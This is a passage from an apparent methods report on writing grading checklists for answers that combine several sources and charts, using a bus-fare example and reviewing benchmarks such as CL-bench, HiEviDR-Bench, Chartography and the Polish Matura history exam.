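The human-written checklists beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points for all seven judges tested. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap was nearly as large for Gemini 3 Pro as for the much less capable GPT-4o-mini.

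The gap is probably smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult comparisons, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. This selection also explains how some judges did worse than chance.

Writing more items didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 checklists instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, two human-written items per question gave 75.4%, compared with 58.0% for its own full checklists.

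The models often missed what the annotators thought important. Of five methods for generating checklists, the best recovered 53.8% of the human items. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human item, a share that Zhang and colleagues call the "hallucination rate". That name is too harsh, because an item can be reasonable even if two annotators didn't think of it. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the generated lists were flawed.

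In one example of what the models' checklists left out, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist requires the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's checklist requires a calculation and checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that invents a rate of 3% over one that asks. A model could easily make the same mistake with the bus-fare question by writing an item that requires the number of riders who came because of free fares, which the sources don't give.

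The models in *RubricBench*, though, had only a short instruction to work from. A builder of multi-passage questions can also give the model the sources, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) did with legal documents in *The Coverage Selection Gap*. They used tasks in which a lawyer reviews a company's papers before a deal. Each task came with an expert-written checklist that the system never saw. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 items on the expert checklist.

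Their system first builds a large pool of candidate items by searching the documents in several ways. One search proposes items freely, and others go through the contract provisions, follow a person or company from document to document, or start from individual facts. A further step adds missing details such as amounts and dates. After the system removed duplicates, the pools held between 336 and 478 candidates. On average, 87.6% of the expert items had a counterpart in the pool.

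Grading with 400 items is impractical, so the system then ranks the candidates. It converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar it is to its five nearest neighbors in the pool. Candidates with the most similar neighbors rank highest, on the assumption that a requirement that recurs often is likely to matter. The top 60 covered only 0.349 of the expert items.

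To find out whether 60 items could have done better, the researchers made a second selection using the expert list. This "greedy" method starts with the candidate that matches the most expert items, then repeatedly adds whichever one matches the most items still uncovered. Builders couldn't use it in practice, because anyone who had the expert list wouldn't need the pool. It does show how much good material the ranking left behind:

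| Number of candidates kept | Coverage by the system's ranking | Coverage by greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

The ranking rule is partly responsible. If a bus-fare pool contains eight versions of "Reports the rail closure" and only one item about the March figure, the eight versions all rank at the top because they resemble one another, and the March item ranks near the bottom. Greedy selection would take one closure item and move on to a different point. The study therefore shows that frequency is a poor guide to which items belong on a short checklist, but a better rule might close much of the gap. Two attempts to have a model prune the pool also left a worse set of items than no pruning.

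These figures come from only four tasks. GPT-5.6 both wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched an expert item, and no person checked its decisions. If it accepted too many matches, the true coverage is lower for both selections. But the gap between the two selections is wide enough on all four tasks that matching errors seem unlikely to explain most of it.

A person could take over the selection. At two and a half minutes per candidate, sorting a pool of 400 would take about 17 hours, which is less than the 28 hours per question that *ResearchRubrics* needed but still a lot of work. A simpler approach, also worth trying, is to ask a model for the whole checklist in one request. In the legal study, this covered 0.782 of the expert items on average across three types of task, compared with 0.872 for the full pool.

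A builder who wants a larger pool will gain more from adding new kinds of search than from repeating existing ones. Adding the search through contract provisions raised coverage by 0.10, and following names across documents raised it by 0.09. All the attempts to generate more items from the existing searches added at most 0.015. Following names across documents seems especially useful for multi-passage questions because it can reveal conflicts between sources. Karkehabadi and colleagues give the example of a report that mentions seven staff bonuses when the attached schedule lists six.

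### Faults in finished checklists

Checklists written by people and by models tend to fail in different ways. Qi and colleagues had three experts criticize 85 checklists from five collections, two written by people and three generated automatically. The experts revised their categories over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of failure. The table lists the eight kinds, with an invented bus-fare example of each and the share of checklists that had it.

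| Failure mode | What is wrong | Bus-fare example | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term has no standard attached | "Explains the rise clearly" | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | "Is accurate, complete and concise" | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | The item lacks the fact or procedure needed to check it | "Reads the chart correctly" | 42% | 47% |
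| Misaligned or rigid | The item grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | "Gives the rise as a percentage" | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the question requires | Nothing on how much free fares explain | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | "Mentions the rail closure" and "Says the trains stopped" | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers score about the same | Every item asks only whether the answer mentions a source | 21% | 40% |
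| Hackable | Padding can earn a top score | "Lists at least ten possible causes" | 0% | 13% |

The sample is small, so the minor differences mean little. The large ones suggest that models write vague items, while people write narrow ones. One of the two human collections was *ResearchRubrics*, so even careful review by three people doesn't guarantee items that are fair to every good answer. The experts also agreed least often about rigid items, 80% of the time against 87% across all the failure modes, presumably because people differ on which details an answer needs.

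Qi and colleagues conclude that models should draft checklists for breadth and experts should then sharpen them. *ResearchRubrics* rejected that arrangement because a model's draft can anchor the experts who edit it. The table doesn't include checklists drafted by a model and edited by hand, so it can't settle the disagreement.

Checklists with fewer faults should produce more accurate grades, but the evidence for this is modest. In the two model-written collections where Qi and colleagues could check, checklists averaged 3.66 faults when the judge disagreed with people about which response was better and 3.15 when it agreed, a correlation of only 0.16. Dixit and Hosseini's experiment is more convincing because it changed one fault and kept everything else fixed, but it tested only bundling.

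Models aren't yet reliable at finding these faults. When Qi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 against the experts' labels, its F1 was 0.86 for subjective wording but 0.44 for ungrounded items and zero for hackable checklists. Dixit and Hosseini used five models to check HealthBench Professional for the same faults. One flagged 11% of the items as non-atomic and another flagged 30%. Agreement on which items were faulty was also low, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. Agreement was much higher when several of the same models marked answers against the items, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.88.

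Trying a checklist on a few answers can reveal some of these problems without an expert classification. Zhang and colleagues spot-checked checklists this way, with responses that their annotators hadn't used. For the bus-fare question, a builder could use the checklist to mark a good answer such as Answer A, which scores 8, and the careless answer that compares only December with June, which scores 1. If the two received similar marks, the checklist would be low-signal. To test whether the checklist is hackable, the builder could mark a third answer that includes every number and date in the sources but lacks a conclusion.

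### Whether checklists improve the grades

A well-written checklist may still not improve the overall verdict. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight judges, from small open models to GPT-4o. They compared using a checklist every time, never, or only when a judge's verdicts were inconsistent across ten runs without one.

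Checklists generally helped the judges pick the better of two responses. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. In these comparisons, using checklists only in the unstable cases made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and writing method. It made no significant difference in any combination when the judges scored a single response from 1 to 5.

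The result for single scores is awkward, because that task is closer to grading an answer to a multi-passage question. But the three people who marked each response didn't agree closely, with a reported correlation of 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones, so no judge could have matched their scores very well. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items that didn't bring the judge closer to the human scores resembled items people had written, which they think may mean the human scoring was inconsistent.

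Another difference is that the judges in this study marked the items and then gave an overall verdict, whereas in the method described here a program adds up the points. A judge that gives its own verdict can mark an essential item as failed and then overlook that failure, as some did in *RubricBench* even with human-written checklists.

For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the best way to write the items on both tasks was to tell the item writer to consider possible answers and put the specifics into the items. This fits the rule about stating the expected fact, although other methods worked better for several of the smaller judges. GPT-4o also had to come up with those facts from the question alone, while the builders of a multi-passage test can take them from a reference answer they have already checked.

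## Items that test comprehension, inference and synthesis

Even a clearly worded item may require very little reading. A system can meet "Reports the rail closure" by copying a line from the letter. To meet "Infers that most of the rise followed the closure", it has to compare the date in the letter with the monthly figures in the chart and draw a conclusion that appears in neither.

The item about the closure tests comprehension, because it checks whether an answer correctly reports a source's content. The item about the rise tests inference, because no source states the conclusion outright, and synthesis, because reaching the conclusion requires two sources.

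### From finding a fact to judging a source

The OECD's *PISA 2018 Reading Framework* makes finer distinctions, dividing reading into locating, understanding and evaluating information, each with several processes. The table below lists in order the processes that matter most for multi-passage questions and matches them to the bus-fare checklist.

| Level | What the reader does | Bus-fare item |
|---|---|---|
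| Find a stated fact | Picks out a phrase or number | Reads the three chart values; reports the rail closure |
| Restate it correctly | Gives the literal meaning of a passage in other words | Reports the council's claim |
| Infer within one source | Connects parts of the same text or chart | None |
| Combine sources | Draws a conclusion from two or more sources | Infers that most of the rise followed the closure |
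| Resolve a conflict | Notices that sources disagree and decides what to make of it | Concludes that the full credit is unsupported |
| Judge reliability | Considers who produced a source and why | None |

Finding a fact requires understanding almost nothing beyond the phrase that states it. Restating the council's claim requires slightly more, because the answer has to present it as a claim. The item that penalizes saying free fares had no effect belongs with the conflict level, because it is meant for a reader who notices the problem with the council's account and then overcorrects.

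The checklist has no item for inference within one source. The obvious candidate, "Says that ridership grew faster after March", overlaps with the item about the closure. But without an inference item, the checklist can't distinguish a system that compared the chart values and ignored the letter from one that only listed the values. The checklist also has no item for reliability, although "Notes that the council is reporting on its own policy" would be a reasonable one.

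Comprehension items are worth only 4 of the 10 points, but they help explain failures on the inference and synthesis items. The OECD similarly argues that when students fail at complex reading, teachers need to know whether weak basic skills were the cause.

Comprehension, inference and synthesis describe what a reader has to do, and are only a rough guide to difficulty. In a PISA trial, one question required students to combine two forum posts. A vet had stated an aspirin dose per kilogram, and students had to notice that the hen's owner never gave its weight. ETS put this question at level 2 on PISA's scale, where higher levels are harder. Another question needed only a research finding stated in a single article, but it was at level 3. A question that required sorting facts from opinions across two web pages was at level 5. These levels are estimates from trial data, but they show that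 a synthesis item can be easier than a comprehension item.

The wording of a question also affects its difficulty. One PISA question about conflicting web pages on cow's milk was only level 2, which ETS attributes to students already knowing from the question that the pages disagreed. Discovering the conflict unaided is harder. Likewise, the same checklist would test less if the bus-fare question mentioned the rail closure.

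An item's official category can also overstate what it tests. In another question about the same web pages, students chose between continuing to drink milk, drinking less and waiting for more evidence, and gave a reason from at least one text. The test classifies this as handling conflict. But the marking guide gives full credit for continuing to drink milk because "Milk has minerals we need to be healthy", a reason that comes straight from the dairy's own page. A student could earn the mark without reading the article against milk. (Several countries also had trouble marking this question consistently, and the test's developers couldn't see how to improve the guide.)

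It therefore makes sense to classify an item by the least a reader has to do to meet it, rather than by what its builder intended or how much thought the best answers show.

### Testing whether an item needs the sources

Builders can find that minimum by removing all the sources, removing one at a time, or altering a fact, and then running the question again. The table shows which bus-fare items a sensible answer could still meet after each removal, leaving aside lucky guesses.

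| Item | No sources | No council report | No letter | No chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the council's claim | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the three chart values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports the rail closure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Infers that most of the rise followed the closure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Concludes that the full credit is unsupported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The item about the rise tests synthesis, because a system fails it when either the letter or the chart is missing. The conclusion item tests synthesis badly, because a system with no sources could earn its 3 points by offering a sound general caution: other things may have changed at the same time, so nobody should credit free fares with the whole rise.

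A builder could reword the conclusion to include its grounds, but that would put two requirements in one item. The builder could instead award the conclusion's points only to answers that also meet the item about the rise.

Altering a fact tests whether the answer follows the source when the source changes. If the builder changes the March figure from 104,000 to 126,000, then 26,000 of the 30,000 extra riders came before the rail closure, and the correct inference is the reverse of the original one. A system that still writes that most of the rise followed the closure has ignored the chart or misread it. The builder has to rewrite the affected items for the altered version. The conclusion again stays the same, since 4,000 of the extra riders still came after the closure.

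This kind of test is especially useful when the answer might be in the model's training data. The date of a famous treaty almost certainly is, whereas bus figures for an invented city can't be. If the builder changes the treaty's date in the source, a model that relies on its training data instead of the source will give the original date.

Removing one source at a time can also expose shortcuts in what researchers call "multi-hop" questions, which are meant to take several linked steps, often through different texts. For example, to answer "Which month in the chart had the most riders after the rail line closed?", a reader is meant to find the closure date in the letter and then the highest later month in the chart. But the correct answer, June, is also the highest month in the whole chart, so a reader can get it without the letter.

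The discussion of shortcuts in *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) goes back to a 2019 paper by Chen and Durrett on the design of multi-hop datasets. *BRIDGE* has 11,857 questions about 262 computer science papers, with the supporting evidence marked for each step. A language model screened the questions for several faults, including single-hop shortcuts.

BRIDGE's results suggest that counting a question's steps isn't enough to tell how much combining it requires. A judge scored answers from 0 to 5, and ChatGPT-5 averaged about 4.4 both on questions with two steps and on those with three or more. It did best on questions about causes, at 4.77, which Xiang and colleagues suggest is because a single part of the paper often supports the answer directly. If they are right, some of these questions need less combining than their labels imply. Each BRIDGE question also concerns just one paper,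 so its steps usually connect passages by the same writers, which rarely disagree in the ways that separate sources can.

### CL-bench without its contexts

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the no-source test on a large scale. Their benchmark, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of supplied material, such as product manuals, legal codes and experimental data. Experts spent about 20 hours on each set and its tasks, and wrote 31,607 yes-or-no items, nearly 17 per task.

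The experts tried to use material that models couldn't already know. They invented some of it, including a fictional country's whole legal system. They also altered real content, such as historical events and scientific definitions, and used specialist or very recent documents that were unlikely to appear much in training data. The altered content makes the altered-fact test part of the benchmark, although CL-bench doesn't run the original and altered versions side by side.

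To check that the tasks required the material, Dou and colleagues removed it from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave them to GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of these tasks, compared with 23.7% of the full set when it had the material. This is strong evidence that models can't do the tasks from memory.

CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every item, so its solve rate is weaker evidence about individual items than about whole tasks. A system could meet half the items on every task and still solve none. One sample item requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* "as stated in Source 1". A model may well know that figure without seeing Source 1, even if it fails the rest of the task. To show that each item needs the sources, builders would have to report the share of items that systems meet without them.

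Dou and colleagues looked at answers that failed even though the model had been given the material. Every model ignored relevant material in at least 55% of these answers and misused it in at least 60%, often doing both in the same answer. Stronger models tended to ignore less, but they misused material about as often as weaker ones. This is what one would expect if finding facts improves sooner than reasoning with them.

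In CL-bench, the tasks that required the most inference were also the hardest. Most tasks involve applying a rule or procedure from the material to a case. One category instead requires models to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, and the average success rate in that category was 11.8%, compared with 17.2% overall. These results are from early 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have changed.

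### What the traceability figures imply

An item that only checks for something the sources state outright may not test inference. In a later analysis of CL-bench, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, traced 71.6% of the items they examined to explicit statements in the task or its material. The figure covers only one kind of item and does not measure whether items require inference, so it does not show that most CL-bench items fail to test it.

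The analysis first sorted 31,592 CL-bench items into content items, which depend on which facts or conclusions the answer gives, and specification items, which depend on whether the answer follows a local rule about its form, procedure, checks or required actions. GPT-5.1 and a separate rule-based program each classified every item, and items on which they disagreed counted as ambiguous. Of all the items, 55.4% were specification, 22.6% content and 22.0% ambiguous.

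In one example involving a log of events, "Identifies event 4072 as the anomaly" is a content item. If the supplied manual requires a particular warning label whenever an event number is missing, "Uses that label" is a specification item. An answer that notices the missing number but labels it differently fails the specification item.

Zhong and colleagues traced only the specification items:

| Where the requirement came from | Share of specification items |
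|---|---|
| An explicit statement | 71.6% |
| A checking procedure or format shown in the material | 21.1% |
| A worked example | 2.0% |
| A repeated convention | 0.8% |
| Item too short to judge | 4.1% |
| Not derivable from the task or material | 0.4% |

Explicit statements account for 12,531 items, or about 40% of the whole benchmark. The tracing excluded the content items, which most resemble the items on a multi-passage checklist, so the table doesn't show how many of them restate a source and how many require a conclusion.

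Even the 40% can involve inference. The manual states the rule about the warning label, but the system still has to work out that an event number is missing and that the rule therefore applies. Tracing an item shows where its requirement comes from, but not how much reasoning it takes to get from that requirement to a correct answer. The same could be true of the bus-fare question if the council report included a rule such as "Credit a policy only with changes that no other event could explain". A conclusion based on that rule would trace to an explicit statement, but the reader would still need all three sources to apply it.

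Explicit requirements can also be hard to satisfy. Only 23.3% of the specification items could be inferred from the user's request, so a system usually had to find the requirement in the material. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the requirements first, then write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. This raised the share of solved tasks from 22.55% to 28.14%. Of the items the model still failed, 83% concerned requirements it had already listed.

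They conclude that specifications are a key bottleneck, and the experiment supports that. But specifications cause so many failures largely because CL-bench has so many of them. On the ordinary run, GPT-5.1 met 76.7% of the specification items and 73.4% of the content items, so the average content item was slightly harder.

According to the analysis, more than half of CL-bench's items test whether a system follows local rules. If someone uses the total score to judge reading, high scores on those items could hide poor inference from the facts. The analysis also didn't count how many sources each item needed, so it doesn't show how much synthesis the benchmark tests.

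### Linking evidence to a conclusion

Test builders can test inference more directly by writing out the steps between the sources and the conclusion and grading each one. *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that search a large collection and write a report. Each of its 2,000 questions has a graph in which evidence nodes hold single facts from texts or images, claim nodes hold intermediate conclusions, and one final node holds the answer. Arrows show which nodes support which. The easy questions average about 5 to 8 nodes, and the hard ones about 9 to 17 in up to four layers.

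For the bus-fare question, the chart values and the closure date would be evidence for the claim that most of the rise followed the closure. That claim and the council's statement would together support the conclusion.

A report can earn up to 20 points each for general quality, retrieval and selection of evidence, citations, claims and the final answer. It must cite at least one relevant piece of evidence to earn points for citations, adequately support its claims with the cited evidence to earn points for claims, and support every required claim to earn points for the answer. If it fails one of these conditions, it also earns nothing for the later stages.

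Similar gates would separate Answers A and B, the two bus-fare answers that tied on 8 points. If credit for the inference required giving the evidence for it, and credit for the conclusion required meeting the inference item, Answer A would fall to 2 points because it quotes no figures, and Answer B would stay at 8. The system with no sources would no longer earn 3 points for a general caution.

That may be unfair to Answer A, depending on the purpose of the test. The writer almost certainly read the chart, since the answer correctly places most of the new riders after 1 April. A gate treats unstated evidence as missing. That seems reasonable for a research report, whose readers need to check the claims, but harsh for a short answer to a question that didn't ask for figures.

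Sun and colleagues tested 16 models in two set-ups, one with a single search and the other with several rounds of searching. The share of reports that passed the final gate ranged from 3.80% to 11.50%. Grok 4.5 with several rounds of searching had the best overall score, and its marks fell steeply on the later stages:

| Part of the score (out of 20) | Wikipedia questions | Research-paper questions |
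|---|---|---|
| General quality | 19.00 | 18.90 |
| Retrieval and selection of evidence | 9.87 | 6.76 |
| Citations | 9.21 | 4.52 |
| Claims | 5.40 | 3.62 |
| Final answer | 2.94 | 1.17 |

A judge who looked only at general quality would have found almost nothing wrong with these reports.

A report that fails an earlier stage gets zero for its final answer even if the answer is correct, so the low marks for the final answer don't mean that most conclusions were false. Grok averaged about 2.1 points for the final answer across both kinds of question. Since no more than 11.5% of its reports reached that stage, the ones that did must have averaged about 18 out of 20. Sun and colleagues also found that most reports failed earlier, at finding the key evidence or building supported claims from it.

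Some of those failures wouldn't occur if the question came with its sources. The Wikipedia collection alone has more than 30 million pieces of text, so a system can fail by not finding the right one. The graphs may also be too narrow. A language model built each graph, and human checkers judged 97.3% of the ones they reviewed acceptable. But an acceptable graph shows one good route to the answer, so a report that takes another may fail the gates.

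A graph with several sources doesn't guarantee synthesis either. One HiEviDR-Bench question requires a system to explain why GenDiE, a text-generating model, scores well on two tests, and then how real-time checking could make it more reliable. The evidence for the first half comes from material on GenDiE, and the evidence for the second is a general passage about checking answers before users see them. The reference answer gives the two halves in turn and adds that they complement each other. Removing the passage on checking would leave the first half of the answer unchanged, so the question mostly tests whether a system can understand two things and put them side by side.

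### A history exam with official marking guides

The benchmarks so far all use criteria written for testing language models. School exams provide an independent comparison because their questions and marking guides were written for people. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the history paper of the Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. They gave each model the 112 short questions from the 2023 to 2025 papers three times, along with the essay topics. The short questions come with texts, photographs, maps or tables, often in combination. The marks followed the exam board's guidelines, and an experienced examiner cross-checked them.

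Many of the questions require a decision and a justification. Candidates might have to say which of two battle plans matches a written description, name the battle, and refer to both sources, so guessing the right plan isn't enough. In this report's terms, the guide combines a comprehension check with a synthesis item.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 96% overall, while the average candidate scored 44.1%. The published papers and answers may have been in the models' training data. Some questions also call for the candidate's own knowledge, so removing the sources wouldn't give as clear a result as it did on CL-bench.

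Among the remaining errors, Trzoss and colleagues noticed that models often reasoned from the content of a source without considering that someone had written it at a particular time. One question asked candidates which of three quoted documents was the oldest. The models recognized the documents, but four of the eight scored zero in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 earned one point in only one of its three. On another question, about which of two chronicle extracts described later events, six models made the same kind of mistake every time.

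The second example is less clear-cut than it looks. The question was about the events in the extracts and required evidence from both, so comparing their content was a natural way to start. Still, the pattern fits the top level of the scale, where a reader has to think about a source as well as read it. A grader using a bus-fare checklist without a reliability item would miss this kind of error.

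The difficulty of questions also differed between people and models. Models were most consistent on questions that combined a picture with a text, but four of the six questions that Trzoss and colleagues list as hardest for candidates were of that type. Builders therefore can't assume that an item that separates strong students from weak ones will do the same for models.

The official guide barely penalized essays for taking the wrong position. Some topics presented a thesis that candidates were supposed to reject or accept only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey did the most to cause Poland's decline in the 17th century. Models often agreed with the thesis anyway, and GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of these essays. Essays that took the wrong position averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right one.

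Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essays reward fluency over historical thinking. That may be too strong, since an examiner can reasonably give high marks to a well-argued case for a debatable position. The essays also supplied no sources, so they weren't multi-passage questions. But the result shows the effect of marking criteria that give little weight to the conclusion. If the bus-fare checklist had no items for the inference and the conclusion, an answer that accurately reported all three sources and then endorsed the council's claim would get full marks.

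### Right answers for wrong reasons

Including the conclusion on the checklist creates the opposite problem, because the judge sees only what the system wrote. Suppose a system misreads the March bar as 110,000, calculates that 20,000 of the 30,000 extra riders came after the closure, and correctly writes that most of the rise followed the closure. It loses 2 points for the chart values but gets full marks for an inference based on a wrong number. If it leaves out its figures, as Answer A does, nobody can tell that it misread the chart.

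Requiring reasons catches some of these cases. In one CL-bench task, GPT-5.2 calculated the correct angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it didn't explain the direction it had assumed for the field or give the units of the position data. The Matura similarly requires a justification from both sources.

A written reason is part of the answer, and it may not show how the system reached its conclusion. A system might draw its conclusion from the assumption that rail closures always send passengers to the buses, then select chart values to support it. Its answer could be identical to that of a system that started with the chart. Changing the March figure and running the question again might reveal the difference, but a judge marking the original answers would have to give both full marks.

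## Items that depend on charts and tables

The letter in the bus-fare question gives the date of the rail closure in words, so an answer can copy it exactly. But the chart may show the March figure only as the height of a bar. A reader then has to estimate a number between two marks on the axis, and two careful readers can easily get slightly different numbers.

Builders can also have difficulty reading a chart when they write the expected value. For *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), one person wrote each chart question and another checked it, and the two initially agreed only 66% of the time. Some of those disagreements may have come from unclear questions, but a builder who has the data behind a chart should still take the expected value from the data instead of reading it off the chart.

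### Four kinds of chart item

| What the reader does | Bus-fare item |
|---|---|
| Reads a value | "Gives June ridership as about 130,000" |
| Compares values | "Says that ridership was higher in March than in December" |
| Describes a trend | "Says that ridership rose slowly until March and steeply afterward" |
| Uses the chart to support or correct a text | "Uses the March figure to show that free fares may not explain the whole rise" |

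These items differ in how precisely a model must read the values. A model could misread the June bar by 10,000 and still describe the trend correctly, but misreading the March bar by 4,000 would make March look the same as December.

Arithmetic makes small errors worse. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* lists computation as a separate category, alongside counting, comparison and pattern analysis.

 

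One computation question in that 2026 study requires the percentage difference between the best and worst models on a chart, so an error in reading either value affects the result. In the bus-fare case, reading the March value as 100,000 makes that value wrong by 4%, but the rise since December wrong by 100%.

An answer can also refer to a chart but contradict it. In an example from *MM-ReportBench* (2026), which tests reports that contain charts, the text claims 20% growth but the chart shows 5%. The report gets half credit for explaining the chart, because the text refers to it, but the numerical claim counts as wrong. A checklist item that only requires the answer to refer to the chart would pass this report despite the error.

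### Writing the expected value

*Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audits the charts that research systems draw by checking each number's value, measure, unit, entity and period. A checklist item that expects a number should specify the same details, for example 130,000 bus riders in the whole city in June. An answer that reports 130,000 *extra* riders is then wrong even though the digits match. The item should also list acceptable forms, such as "130k", or "130" if the answer says it is counting in thousands.

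The accepted range is harder to set. If the bars have no printed values, an answer that reads June as 128,000 should pass. Ridership would still have risen by 28,000, with 24,000 of that after the rail closure, so the argument hardly changes.

Another answer reads March as 100,000 instead of 104,000. The error is only 4,000, but that is the entire rise before the closure. With this reading, three months of free fares seem to have attracted nobody, which makes the mistake described in the penalty item more likely.

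| Rule | June read as 128,000 (1.5% off) | March read as 100,000 (3.8% off) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% | Pass | Pass |
| Within 2% | Pass | Fail |
| Within 1% | Fail | Fail |
| Own range for each bar: 127,000–133,000 for June, 102,000–106,000 for March | Pass | Fail |

Under the 5% rule, the second answer could earn all ten points, or eight if it also said that free fares had no effect. With a separate range for each bar, it would lose two more points.

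The 5% rule accepts a numeric answer if it is within 5% of the true value. *ChartAgent* (2025) notes that the rule was standard in early chart benchmarks, including PlotQA in 2020 and ChartQA in 2022. Masry and colleagues kept it because many charts have no numeric labels, although they held their own annotators to discrepancies under 1%. They exempted years because, as *ChartM³* (2025) shows, the rule would accept any year from 1900 to 2100 when the right answer is 2000.

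Recent papers allow different margins of error. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still uses 5%. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) uses 2% because people's estimates from unlabeled charts consistently fell within that margin. *Bar-JEPA* (2026) reports results at both levels. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests software that converts document pages into text and data, and its scoring allows small differences when a value has to be estimated from an axis.

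*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 questions about charts that professionals use. Where an answer needs an accepted range, the expert who writes the question sets it, rather than applying a fixed percentage. For example, a four-year-old girl's median height on a growth chart is 101 cm, and answers from 100 to 101 cm are accepted. The 5% rule would accept anything from about 96 to 106 cm.

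Ranges set by hand can be questionable too. One model failed with an answer of 101.5 cm, though Garre and colleagues say that a growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within half a centimeter. The answer would have passed if the range had been centered on 101 cm.

A builder therefore needs to consider both how precisely people can read the chart and how large an error would change the argument. If the gridlines are too coarse to distinguish 104,000 from 100,000, no range of accepted answers will fix the bus-fare item. The builder should print the values above the bars or rewrite the item so it doesn't depend on the difference.

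Testing the finished item also helps. Doulcet and colleagues make one change at a time to a correct output and check that the score falls by a suitable amount. In one test, they inserted a decimal point into a table cell, turning 35 into 3.5, and found that their scoring program treated some of these changes as rewording. After they fixed the program, the share of tables with a large enough penalty rose from 56% to 98%. The builder of the bus-fare item could check that changing 104,000 to 100,000 in a perfect answer lowers the score, and that changing 104,000 to "104k" does not.

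### Showing the judge the chart or its values

The judge can grade a chart item from the image or from a written expected value. With only the image, it has to read the chart itself. If it misreads the March value of 104,000 as 100,000, it will fail a correct answer and pass one with the same error.

Different models sometimes misread a chart in the same way. In one *Chartography* task, about a diagram of flows between sectors, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones. If any of them had graded answers from the image alone, it would probably have marked the correct answer wrong.

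*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges tended to favor the more informative answer while paying little attention to the image. On the bus-fare question, such a judge could reward an answer for quoting many figures, even if they were wrong.

When a checklist item states the value from a chart or table in words, the judge only has to compare two numbers. Garre and colleagues chose this method for *Chartography* so that the judge couldn't replace the expert's reading with its own. In *GDP.pdf*, Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) do the same for questions about professional documents, and write each item so that the judge needs neither the document nor the reference answer.

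This protects the grades from the judge's misreadings but not from the builder's, which would affect every answer. The marking itself can be reliable when the right answer is short and definite. In *HakushoBench*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 mark answers to questions of this kind about charts and tables in Japanese government reports. Its verdicts agreed with human judgment 95% of the time (kappa 0.90).

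Words are the better choice for the three bus-fare values because the builder already knows them. But an answer might also mention ridership in May, which a judge with only those three values couldn't check, so the builder could give the judge the chart's full data table. Doulcet and colleagues made a similar change. Their earlier benchmark checked at most ten points per chart, while the new one has complete tables for all 1,025 charts, so it can catch errors anywhere in them. With a full table, the judge would need the image only for things the table can't show, such as a misleading axis.

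### How often models misread charts and tables

Leading models rarely misread simple charts. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a short quiz on images of charts and tables. Five of them got every one-step question right and scored 91% to 96% on two-step questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% on one-step questions and 93% on two-step questions. Models don't usually do worse on easier questions, so something other than misreading may be involved. Gemini's average stated confidence was about 98 out of 100, so it would not have helped spot the errors.

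Results are lower on more varied charts. Chan, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations*, tested nine models in August 2026 on 689 questions from ChartQAPro. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 83% overall, with 88% on bar charts and 81% on line charts. The researchers allowed a 5% error on most numbers, so some accepted readings might fail a stricter item.

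The best model scored only 45% on *Chartography*. *Chartography* kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed, and an answer had to get every part right, so the score doesn't reflect a typical error rate. The kinds of error are more informative than the score. Models often found the right curve but misjudged its position. Longer reasoning often didn't help, because the models worked out further consequences of the wrong value instead of rereading the chart.

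In *GDP.pdf*, the most common error with tables was taking a number from the wrong cell, row or column, especially when the table had merged cells or stacked headings. On a question about employee benefits, one model used the wrong length-of-service band, and another found the right band but reported numbers that weren't in it.

A percentage tolerance is a bad idea for tables, because neighboring cells often hold similar numbers. The item should give the exact printed value, allow only for rounding, and name the row and column.

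### How MMDeepResearch-Bench checks visual evidence

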